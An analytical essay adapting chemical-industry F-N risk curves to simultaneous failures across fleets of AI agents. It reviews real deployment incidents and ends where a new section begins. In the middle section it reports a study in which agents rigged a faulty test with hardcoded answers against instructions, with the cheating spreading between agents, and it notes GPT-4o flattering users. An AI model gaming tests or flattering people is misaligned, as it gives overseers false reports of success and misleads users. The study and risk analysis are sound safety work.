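# F-N curves and aversion to large simultaneous failures in fleets of AI agents

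## Frequency-number curves and the limits drawn on them

A frequency-number curve, or F-N curve, shows how often accidents harm N or more people on a graph, usually with logarithmic axes. Engineers draw these curves for chemical plants, dams and nuclear reactors. Some regulators draw a limit on the same graph, and some of those limits are stricter for one large accident than for many small ones that cause the same total harm.

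Companies that run AI agents face a similar choice. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as settling a billing query or issuing a refund. A fleet is all the running copies of an agent that share a model, prompt, tools or serving system.

Suppose two agents each handle 10,000 customers a day. The first gives wrong answers to one customer in a thousand, at random, or about ten a day. The second is wrong for all 10,000 customers on one day in a thousand, roughly once in three years, and right for everyone on the other days. Both average ten errors a day, and a customer of either has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a wrong answer tomorrow. Does it matter which one a company runs, and should the second be limited more tightly than the first?

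Regulators of hazardous industry have had to answer that question with numerical criteria for deaths from fires, explosions and toxic clouds. There seems to be no established counterpart for AI agents, so applying the method to them means reasoning by analogy, which requires understanding what the curves measure.

### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance, usually per year, that an activity harms one given person. Societal risk is the frequency of harmful events, broken down by the number of people they harm. *Safety Standards*, a chapter of TU Delft's online engineering textbook, defines individual risk as the probability of an accident times the probability that the accident would kill the person in question. Suppose a storage tank explodes once in 10,000 years, and the blast has a 1 in 100 chance of killing somebody who lives at a certain address. The individual risk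 there is one in a million per year. It stays one in a million if a developer replaces the house with a block of flats, although an explosion could then kill far more people.

TU Delft illustrates the difference with a car. Suppose a fairly safe model has a technical fault with a 1 in 100,000 chance per car per year of killing somebody. A buyer may well accept that, since the average Dutch death rate in traffic is about 4 in 100,000. With 1,000 of these cars on the road, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year, or one in a century. With ten million, it is 100 a year. The public may find that intolerable, even though each driver's risk is the same as before.

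However, the example doesn't account for the clustering of harm. If each failure kills one person, the 100 deaths occur in 100 separate crashes, so the total grows ten-thousandfold without a single large accident. The two AI agents, by contrast, have the same total harm and differ only in how much of it occurs at once.

A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people could die in a single event. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, limits the yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, and treats a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. It also explains that these limits are not enough, because an activity can put each person at low risk while the total risk across everyone exposed is still unacceptable, as the political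 response to a railway disaster may show.

HSE also distinguishes societal risk, which can be counted, from societal concern, which includes public outcry and loss of confidence in the regulator. An F-N curve shows only societal risk. Societal concern can still lead to regulation, as when Britain began licensing providers of adventure activities after four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, even though the historic risk of death was low.

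### Building the curve

An F-N curve starts from a list of possible accidents, each with an estimated frequency and death toll. The list below is an invented example for a small chemical site.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency per year | Frequency of at least that many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 1 | 0.006 | 0.0086 |
| Fire | 3 | 0.002 | 0.0026 |
| Explosion | 10 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 |
| Toxic cloud | 50 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

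The last column gives the curve, whose values come from adding the frequencies from the bottom row upwards. Only the toxic cloud kills 50 or more people, so F(50) is 0.0001. The explosion and the cloud both kill ten or more, so F(10) is 0.0005 + 0.0001, and so on up to F(1), which counts every accident on the list. The curve is flat between the listed numbers. For example, F(20) equals F(50) because no accident on the list kills between 20 and 49 people. The plotted curve is a staircase that descends to the right. It can never rise, because an accident that kills at least 11 people also kills at least ten. The axes are logarithmic because both quantities range over several powers of ten.

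The sum of F(n) over every whole number n from 1 up is the expected number of victims per year. The toxic cloud, for example, adds 0.0001 to each value from F(1) to F(50), so it adds 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005 to the sum, which is its expected number of victims per year. Every other accident likewise adds its own expected yearly toll.

For the invented site, multiplying deaths by frequency for each size of accident and adding the results gives 0.006 + 0.006 + 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.022 deaths a year. Adding the curve's values at each number of deaths from 1 to 50 gives 0.0086 + 2 × 0.0026 + 7 × 0.0006 + 40 × 0.0001, which is also 0.022.

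Two activities with the same average harm have F-N curves with the same sum, and only the shape can differ. Shifting harm from small accidents to large ones lowers the left end of the curve and extends the right end. A regulator who cares only about average harm needs only the sum. A regulator who sets a limit that falls more steeply with n than the average requires is treating the shape as important too.

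### Limit lines

To judge a curve, a regulator draws a second line on the graph and asks that the curve stay under it. The usual formula is

F(n) ≤ C/n^a

where C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents with at least one death, and so sets the height of the line, and a is its slope. On logarithmic axes the line is straight. Some criteria also add a cut-off in frequency or in number of deaths.

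If the limit line has a slope of 1, the permitted frequency of accidents that kill n or more people falls tenfold when n rises tenfold. This line is conventionally called risk neutral because n times the permitted frequency is the same everywhere along it. With a slope of 2, the permitted frequency falls a hundredfold for the same rise in n. TU Delft calls that line risk averse and attributes it to the public's aversion to large numbers of deaths, but that claim needs evidence.

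A slope of 2 can also come out of a calculation. TU Delft reproduces one by the Dutch technical committee on flood defences, which started from a limit for the whole country:

E(N) + k·σ(N) ≤ 100·β

E(N) is the expected number of deaths per year from an activity, and σ(N) is its standard deviation, which measures how much the yearly number varies around that average. The committee proposed k = 3. The factor β represents how much risk people accept from the activity, and ranges from 100 for mountain climbing to 0.01 for a factory next door.

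The standard deviation is what penalises bunching. Compare a plant that kills one person with probability 0.01 a year with a plant that kills 100 people together with probability 0.0001. Both have an expected toll of 0.01. The standard deviation is about 0.1 for the first and about 1 for the second. (TU Delft's own table prints 0.1 for both, to three decimals or so, because its formula fits 100 people who die independently of one another. When one accident kills them all, the figure is ten times larger.)

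Now suppose the country has M independent sites, each of which kills n people at once with a small probability p. The national standard deviation is close to n·√(M·p), and if accidents are rare enough the average is small beside three times that. The national limit then becomes 3·n·√(M·p) ≤ 100·β. Squaring both sides and solving for p gives

p ≤ (100·β / (3·√M))² / n²

which is a limit line with a slope of 2. The square comes from the standard deviation. With 1,000 sites and β = 0.03, the constant in front is 0.001, and the line is the one that Dutch authorities have used for chemical installations.

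The match depends on a β of 0.03. TU Delft's table of policy factors gives factories and fuel stations a β of 0.01, which would put the line nine times lower. The derivation shows how a dislike of volatile years could lead to a slope of 2, but it is a weaker explanation of the Dutch constant's value.

### The British and Dutch criteria

Limit lines of this kind began in nuclear engineering. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority plotted the frequency of reactor accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine they would release, and drew a line to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 put deaths on the horizontal axis instead, and compared the curve for 100 nuclear plants with curves for air crashes, dam failures, earthquakes and other disasters.

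HSE based the British criterion for chemical sites on a political decision about Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames with people living close by. HSE studied the installations there, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets out the resulting criterion. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE conceded that the F-N method has drawbacks but defended it as helpful "in the absence of much else".

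The Dutch line is 0.001/n², for each facility. Dutch policy calls societal risk "group risk" and counts accidents with ten or more deaths.

Comparing the two requires assuming a slope for the British criterion, which is a single point. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a circular for inspectors, drew a line with a slope of 1 through the point and cited past accidents in support. (COMAH is the set of British regulations on major accident hazards; ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the legal standard for reducing risk.) Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the British line becomes 0.01/n.

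| Deaths in one accident | British point, extended at slope 1 | Dutch line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | once in 1,000 years | once in 100,000 years | 100 |
| 50 or more | once in 5,000 years | once in 2.5 million years | 500 |
| 100 or more | once in 10,000 years | once in 10 million years | 1,000 |

The invented chemical site passes the British line at every point but fails the Dutch one. Its frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths is 60 times the Dutch limit, and its frequency of accidents with 50 or more is 250 times the limit. The two countries are neighbours with similar industries, and both lines were applied to the same kind of accident.

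Some of the gap exists because the two lines serve different purposes. The British line marks what is intolerable, and a site below it still has to reduce its risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The circular placed the boundary of broadly acceptable risk, below which little further attention is needed, about a hundred times lower, at roughly 0.0001/n. The Dutch line meets this lower boundary at exactly ten deaths. Beyond that point the Dutch line is the stricter of the two, by a margin that grows with n. This part of the gap comes from the Dutch line's steeper slope, not from a difference in wording.

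The circular had already moved away from curves with a built-in aversion. It noted that research had questioned explicit weighting by size, and said inspectors should prefer the expected number of deaths, which is the sum of F(n). It gave the British limit in those terms as 75,000, with no unit. The number makes sense as deaths per million years, because summing 0.01/n from one death to 1,000 gives 0.075 deaths a year.

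Both criteria apply to one site at a time. HSE's unit is a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls within one boundary. Neither country adds up the curves of every plant in an industry and tests the total, so a limit line means little until its unit is specified. HSE also warned that its numbers apply directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. An AI agent that sends 10,000 people the wrong refund is even less like an industrial installation. The form of the method may still be usable for such an agent, but there is no good reason to reuse the constants.

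### How the limits stand now

The British and Dutch numbers were never hard legal limits, and both have lost some of their official standing. The recorded changes had more practical causes than critics' long-standing doubts about whether a limit line can lead to consistent decisions.

In Britain, HSE says in its current account of how it regulates that the principles of the 2001 document have not changed and that it still relies on them, though they are not guidance for the companies it regulates. The document is now in the National Archives. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors on what is reasonably practicable, but it did not intend to change the principles.

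HSE's guidance on enforcement was inconsistent. The circular that drew the slope of 1 stated that HSE's current policy was not to enforce risk reduction where the risk was purely societal. Companies were to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, and larger improvements could wait until old plant was due for replacement. A companion circular, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, instructed inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately, and to insist on a measure if either one showed it to be reasonably practicable.

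HSE has since withdrawn both circulars and last updated their pages on 30 January 2026. The rule against enforcement is therefore evidence of past policy, and it is unclear whether inspectors still follow it. HSE's circular *COMAH Safety Reports* tells assessors that judgements about what is reasonably practicable must take account of the potential for many deaths at once. Its page carried no withdrawal notice when HSE updated it in February 2024.

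The F-N curve is meanwhile returning to British practice through a guideline on risk assessment for major hazard sites, which a forum of chemical companies and regulators has been writing since 2021. Neilson and Nicholls, an HSE official and a consultant, describe in their presentation *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH* how a site's operator combines its accident scenarios into one cumulative F-N curve and tests the curve against HSE's criteria. They add that companies often mistake the 2001 document for industry guidance. *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*, an article in Chemical Industry Journal from a consultancy involved in the work, reported that the draft was in consultation, that publication was due later in 2026, and that the regulator would expect sites to meet the guideline.

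Until 2024, the Dutch line was a guide value. A local authority could approve a plant above it but had to give reasons, and had to justify the risk even when the plant stayed below it. The Environment and Planning Act took effect on 1 January 2024, together with a decree on the quality of the living environment (*Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving*). NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020) explained in advance that the new rules would no longer prescribe the calculated F-N curve. The authority must still take into account the yearly chance that an accident kills ten or more people. It can calculate the group risk itself, ask the applicant to calculate it, or use "attention areas".

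An attention area is a zone in which a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could kill people indoors. For fire, the edge is where heat radiation falls to 10 kilowatts per square metre. The Dutch government's note on its risk software lists these areas and the individual risk at each location as the calculations the rules require.

This approach now uses frequency only to exclude very rare accidents. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing for municipalities and provinces, put the threshold at once in a billion years, though a possible change to once in a hundred million was still under discussion. The edge of the zone is set by the furthest-reaching accident that is more likely than the threshold.

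The reasons for the change were mostly practical. According to the same briefing, an evaluation of the old policy had found that its terms and the F-N graph did not fit the way officials and citizens think about risk. Planners also used the calculation as a final check, when it was too late to move a building or alter a plant. Zones on a map come into the discussion earlier, and councillors can understand them.

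Local authorities still use the old standard. Provincie Zuid-Holland, in *Een overzicht van de veranderingen tussen de huidige en toekomstige beleidsregels*, keeps a reference value under the new Act and specifies when an applicant must still calculate the group risk and when a description in words is enough. If the result exceeds the reference value, extra requirements apply, and if those do not lower it enough, the province's politicians decide. A municipal policy in the Gemeenteblad (2026), the official gazette of Dutch municipalities, likewise defines the guide value as the standard for judging a calculated group risk.

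## How one fault makes every copy of an agent fail

A chemical explosion can kill many people at once because they live or work near the same tank. An AI agent can harm many customers at once because the same software handles all their cases. This can happen even if the customers live on different continents and one customer's wrong refund does no damage to the next.

### What the copies share

In a company with 200 clerks, each clerk learned the job separately, and they make different mistakes on different days. A bad new rule in the staff manual could mislead all of them, but they would read it at different times, some would remember the old rule, and a few would ask a supervisor whether the new one was right.

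A company with 200 copies of an agent is running the same software 200 times. Every copy has the same weights, the billions of numbers that make up the language model. Every conversation starts from the same system prompt, the standing instructions the company writes for the agent. The copies also search the same documents, run on the same servers and call the same tools, such as the program that issues refunds. One shared fault in any of these layers can make many copies fail in the same way, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

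*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, argues that a workforce of independently minded employees has no analogue to one fault making every copy of an agent fail. This slightly overstates the difference, since clerks share a manual and a computer system, and a fault in either can affect many of them at once. But the copies lack the differences in habit and memory that keep some clerks from following a bad instruction.

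Copies with the same fault don't all give the same answer, because each handles a different conversation and language models usually generate text partly at random. The fault therefore often raises the chance of failure in each conversation without making failure certain.

### Faults at each layer

A fault in a new version's weights reaches every copy of the model as fast as the company replaces the old version. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began rolling out a new version of its GPT-4o model on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the changes seem to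 have weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and a small group of trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released it. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but not how many received a harmful answer.

A system prompt is only text, so changing it can spread a fix or a mistake to every new conversation much faster than replacing the weights can. OpenAI first responded to the flattery by changing the prompt late on Sunday night. It began restoring the old weights on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

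Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made such a mistake in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. On 16 April 2026 it added a line to the system prompt that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line. The fault affected three different models inside Claude Code, but not customers who used the same models through Anthropic's programming interface, which did not include that prompt.

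A drop of that size is hard for any one customer to notice. If a company handled 10,000 cases a day and three more in every hundred failed, it would have 300 extra failures a day, and each would look like ordinary bad luck.

The program that runs the agent's steps, often called the harness, is shared too. On 26 March Anthropic changed it so that Claude Code would discard old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. This should have happened once per return, but a bug made it happen again at every later step. The agent kept working without any record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. Sessions that had never been idle for that long were unaffected.

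A default setting can also spread a fault to many copies. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code, and most users kept the default although they could have changed it. The three changes began and ended on different dates and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first complaints from normal feedback. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool unusable for complex engineering. Neither the complaints nor the 3% figure measures how many customers got worse code.

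A fault in a tool blocks one kind of action for every copy that calls it. In November 2025, Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, found a bug that made tool calls fail, according to a copy of its status notice (Pingoru, *Decagon incident*, 2025). An agent whose tool calls fail may still converse fluently, but it cannot look up an order.

Agents get facts about a company's products and rules from retrieved documents. On 14 July 2026 a fault at an outside provider disrupted document search for the agent of Gorgias, another customer-service company. Gorgias' *AI Agent knowledge retrieval degradation* (2026) explains that the agent sometimes failed to retrieve help articles and guidance, and could answer from the conversation alone. A customer who asked about returns might have received a plausible answer that was not based on the shop's returns policy. Gorgias did not publish the share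 of answers that went wrong.

Such faults can also affect only the agents that share an incidental trait, such as when they were created. In the autumn of 2025, the search system behind the AI agents of Zendesk, a maker of customer-service software, became overloaded with data. Zendesk (2025) reported delays and failures for customers in the European Union whose bots were created before 9 October. Newer bots in the same region could import documents normally.

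Serving means running a model on hardware and sending each request to a machine. A serving fault can spoil answers even when the weights and the prompt are correct. It takes effect from the next request, but affects only requests that pass through the faulty part of the system.

In August and September 2025 Anthropic had three such overlapping faults, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes. The largest was a routing error that sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong type of server. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) put the share of misrouted requests at 0.8% at first and 16% in the worst hour. Exposure varied by platform even though the model's weights were identical. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and was below 0.0004% on Google's.

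The fault affected a much larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one request go to the wrong server. This is partly because one person sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance (1 − 0.992⁴⁵) of being affected at least once. But the requests weren't independent, because the system tended to send a user's later requests to the same server as the earlier ones. As a result, some people received many bad answers and others none.

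A serving fault can also stop an agent altogether. In April 2026 the software company Intercom released code that made its customer-service agent, Fin, depend on model files that its servers had not yet loaded. Intercom (2026) reported that Fin could not reliably respond until engineers reversed the change. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors Rate on ChatGPT Agent* (2025) records a milder episode of increased errors in November 2025. The fault may also lie with a supplier. Zendesk (2026) reported that its agents slowed down or failed for some customers in June 2026 because of trouble at OpenAI.

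### Quiet faults last longer

The incidents differ greatly in how long they lasted.

| Incident | What customers met | Time until the company found it | Time until repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decagon, tools | Failed actions | Not published | 12 minutes after the first notice |
| Intercom, serving code | No reliable reply | "Shortly after" release | 27 minutes |
| Zendesk, fault at OpenAI | Slow or failed replies | Not published | 52 minutes |
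| Gorgias, document search | Answers without the shop's documents | Not published | 10.5 hours |
| Claude Code, system prompt | Slightly worse code | Up to 4 days | 4 days |
| GPT-4o, weights | Flattery | About 3 days | About 5 days |
| Claude Code, discarded reasoning | Forgetfulness | Over a week | 15 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4, routing | Worse answers to some requests | About 3 weeks before an investigation began | 30 days for the main fix |

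Faults that caused errors or silence ended within an hour, while those that caused plausible but worse answers lasted from most of a working day to a month. An agent that doesn't reply sets off alarms and brings complaints at once, but a customer may not recognise a slightly worse answer as wrong. Anthropic began to investigate the serving faults only after complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and in its public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users for reports that helped isolate the bugs.

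Eight incidents are too few to establish a rule, and there are exceptions. Zendesk's overloaded search system caused visible failures but still took 13 days to repair, because the company had to add capacity. The public record probably also exaggerates the contrast, since nobody may ever notice a quiet fault that ends within an hour.

The size of an event depends heavily on how long the fault lasts. If an agent handles 10,000 cases a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, a total failure that lasts 27 minutes spoils about 190 cases. A fault that spoils only 0.8% of cases but lasts 30 days spoils 2,400. A company that watched only for total outages would miss this second, larger event.

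### Weaknesses that wait for a trigger

Some errors are present in every copy from the start but appear only in certain cases. Suppose a shop's refund agent has always miscalculated refunds on orders paid in two currencies. Customers with such orders ask for refunds at different times, so the failures are spread out over time, although the same customers may be affected whenever they come back.

A shared fault, as used here, starts at a particular time. The agent handles an ordinary order correctly on Monday, somebody changes the prompt that night, and on Tuesday every copy handles such orders wrongly. Contagion is different because one copy's failure causes the next. If one copy writes a mistaken refund rule into a file that other copies consult, they may start to apply it.

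Engineers can tell these causes apart by experiment. If they rerun Tuesday's failed cases on Monday's software, the failures from the prompt change disappear, but the two-currency orders still fail. Isolating the first failing copy stops contagion, but not failures caused by a bad prompt or an old weakness.

Real incidents often require both a new fault and a trigger. Claude Code's forgetfulness required both a bug and a user who had been away for an hour. In October 2025 a new Zendesk feature created duplicate tickets and failed to pass on some cases. Zendesk (2025) found that the problems affected a small subset of customers with advanced routing settings, and expected most others to see no difference.

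An old weakness can also produce a large event if something outside the fleet triggers it in many copies at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that the cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at one point and that Waymo cars stopped mid-journey and disrupted traffic.

Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes ask for confirmation before it crossed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks early on, when it was being especially cautious, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. In this larger power cut, so many requests arrived together that they formed a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

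Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receives 15. If 60 a minute arrive for ten minutes, the team falls behind by 40 each minute and ends with 400 unanswered requests. A car that joins the queue then waits 20 minutes, even though each check takes no longer than before. The cars' software had not changed that day, and a test of one car at one dark junction could easily have shown nothing wrong.

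The failure was partial. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals successfully, but the company did not publish how many cars stalled, so the share of the fleet that failed is unknown. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over, and sent them back to their depots in waves. It then began giving every car more information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively, but an error in that update would also be a fault shared by every car.

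### Failures that spread from copy to copy

Contagion needs a channel, such as a message, a shared file or a common memory. Reid and colleagues describe how an error travels along a chain of agents when each accepts the previous one's output as valid. They cite Barrak's study of a chain in which one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them. If all the agents in a chain use the same model, they are also likely to have the same blind spots, which makes contagion easier.

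The largest experiments on this are in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which tested six commercial models in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade attempts to get round the test. An agent could obey by submitting correct code that failed, or by reporting the problem. It cheated if it made the wrong test pass, for instance with code that recognised the test's input and returned the expected answer.

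All the agents ran on the same model weights. Only 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, a shared file showed each agent what its teammates had submitted and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Over five rounds, each agent could see the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. In the networks where cheating spread most, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

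Contagion from the planted cheater can't account for all of that. The cheater had six neighbours, and each network contained 191 agents whose behaviour counted, besides the cheater and 64 agents that Vaid had set to be honest. At most 3% of the 191 could have seen the planted code directly, yet 11% cheated in that first round. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. A further experiment suggests that seeing teammates fail was one cause, because 14% of agents cheated after they saw six honest teammates fail the test, and none did when they saw no earlier work. Many copies responded to the same situation in the same way, which is closer to an old weakness with a common trigger than to contagion. Differences between tasks may also explain part of the gap between 44% and 2%, because all 3,055 agents on a second problem followed the rule.

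Better evidence of contagion comes from an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the shared file. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for its gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so the danger depends heavily on the model. Rejecting cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

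In the same experiments, some agents shared a fault in their instructions. In one set of teams, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents that had an empty file and no such sentence. A company that saw a sudden rise in cheating across its agents could easily mistake the effect of a single shared sentence for contagion.

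All the tasks were programming problems with a wrong test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The percentages therefore can't predict how often refund agents would copy one another's errors. But seeing an accepted cheat raised later cheating more when the conversation continued than when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In continued conversations, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time after seeing an accepted cheat, against 32% for agents that had not seen one. When only the notes were passed on, the rates were 39% and 32%.

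How far contagion goes depends on R, the average number of further failures each failure causes. In the simplest model, if R is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the failure can spread through a large part of the fleet. Cutting links between copies lowers R.

Cutting links does not help against a shared fault. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, make this point in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* with a mathematical model of a fleet that uses one underlying AI model. They treat a bad update as a common shock and contagion as a separate process with a threshold like the one above. They measure severity by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst given share of outcomes, such as the worst 5% of years. The common shock keeps expected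 shortfall above a minimum, however large the fleet grows. Dividing the fleet into separate groups can slow contagion, but it does not remove this minimum if every group depends on the same AI model. The numbers in the mathematical model are illustrative, so it does not show how high the minimum is for any real fleet.

Shared faults are probably the greater danger for most customer-service agents at present. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected their agents to one another. Customer-service agents usually had a narrow task, and often only one was active in a given case. Coding agents were the main exception, because they already start other agents to work on parts of a job in parallel.

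## Drawing a frequency-number curve for a fleet of agents

For a chemical plant, N is the number of deaths. Deaths are easy to recognise, and a tank explosion is clearly one accident. It is harder to decide what to count when an AI agent issues wrong refunds for six weeks, deletes files or gives bad advice. No regulator seems to have settled this, but editors of AI incident databases and officials who write rules on computer failures at banks have faced similar problems.

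### One fault, one event

Suppose a change to the prompt makes a refund agent fail in 0.8% of its 10,000 daily cases, and nobody notices for six weeks. That is 80 failed cases a day, or 3,360 in all. The graph could show these as one event of size 3,360, 42 events of size 80, or 3,360 events of size 1.

Economic theory leaves the choice open. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) treats a catastrophe as a "bunching" of deaths that share a cause, a time, a place or a group of victims.

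For agents, it makes most sense to count by fault, because a company can test for and repair a shared fault. An event is all the harm that one shared fault causes between the change that introduced it and its repair. Counting by day would split the faults that go unnoticed longest into several smaller events, and counting each customer separately would leave no large events. To decide whether two failures belong to the same event, engineers can ask whether undoing a single change would have prevented both.

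This definition can be hard to apply to real incidents. On its status page, Anthropic reported three overlapping serving faults from August and September 2025 as a single incident. One was the routing error. Another was a wrong server setting that sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, which sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's choices. These count as three events because fixing one would not have fixed the others.

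The routing error counts as one event, even though it affected far more requests after Anthropic changed its load balancing, because correct routing would have prevented the failures both before and after that change. The compiler fault had existed for months, but an older workaround had hidden it. Its event starts in late August, when engineers removed the workaround and answers got worse.

The decline of Claude Code in the spring of 2026 is harder to count. Users experienced one long slump, but counting by fault gives three events. Anthropic also found that the prompt line limiting the agent's word count caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes", so undoing any one of several changes might have prevented it. That harm is still one event, and counting it once for each change would overcount it.

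Old weaknesses have no starting date. For example, the refund agent that has always miscalculated orders in two currencies might fail two customers a day for three years. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) requires banks and other financial companies to treat recurring minor computer incidents as one major incident if they occur at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and are large enough together. Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) reproduces a nearly identical EU rule for providers of digital services such as cloud computing.

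With a six-month window, the three years of wrong refunds become six events of about 365 customers each. The window's length is arbitrary, but without a window, an engineer could trace nearly every error a language model makes to the same weights, and the model's entire deployment would count as a single event.

If a company finds a fault after six weeks, the fault's duration is counted from the change that caused it, not from its discovery. The bank rule also measures duration from the moment an incident occurs. If a bank can't establish that moment, it counts from detection, or from the first sign of the incident in its logs if it knows the trouble began earlier. Under this fallback, a company with poor logs could record a six-week fault as a one-day event.

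Sometimes nobody can date the harm. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process. It is also hard to say when the harm ended, because some families lost their children to foster care. The paper describes a tension between recording one umbrella event and recording a separate incident for each family.

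The same database has a partial solution. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) define a variant as an incident with the same causes, similar harm and the same system as one already on record. Each entry gets an incident number followed by a variant number. They meant this to save editors' time, but it would also suit an F-N curve, since the incident number identifies the event and the count of variants gives its size. The public database can't supply these counts because most of its reports come from the press, but a company could compile them from its own logs.

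### Who counts as harmed

N could be the number of customers or the number of cases. The 3,360 wrong refunds might involve 3,360 customers or a few hundred repeat customers, and the two counts were far apart in the routing incident. Counting customers is closer to the original method, which counts deaths and therefore counts each person at most once. Cases are easier to log, and a company can report both.

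The bank rule has thresholds for both. An incident meets one if it affects more than 10% of a service's clients, or more than 100,000 of them. It meets another if the number of affected transactions exceeds 10% of the daily average. Read literally, the second threshold compares the whole incident with a single day's business, so a fault that goes unnoticed eventually reaches it. The refund fault would do so on its thirteenth day, with 1,040 spoiled cases against a threshold of 1,000. By then it would also have passed the 24-hour threshold for duration, and an incident that meets two thresholds is major if the service is critical.

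Banks must also count clients who could not use the service. Under this rule, an agent that fails to reply and an agent that deletes a customer's files each add one to N, so the curve also needs a minimum level of harm.

The minimum harm that counts toward N can matter more than anything else. For OpenAI's faulty version of GPT-4o, N could run to hundreds of millions if every flattering answer counts as harm, but it is much smaller, and unknown, if it includes only people who acted on such an answer and suffered for it.

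A company could set the minimum harm it counts in advance, for example a loss of more than €20 or more than an hour of the customer's time. It could also draw separate curves for reversible and irreversible harm. A deleted file with a good backup would belong on the reversible curve, if it counted at all. The AI Incident Database would record the deletion whether or not it met the company's minimum, because the database's definition of an incident includes near harm (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares this definition with the OECD's). An F-N curve has to leave out near harm so that N measures only actual damage.

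Paeth and colleagues warn of harms spread over thousands of people that nobody can observe in any one person. A company can still estimate N for these harms without knowing who was affected. If an agent's failure rate rises from 2% to 5% on 10,000 cases, about 300 cases went wrong because of the change, even though nobody can say which 300.

### Money instead of customers

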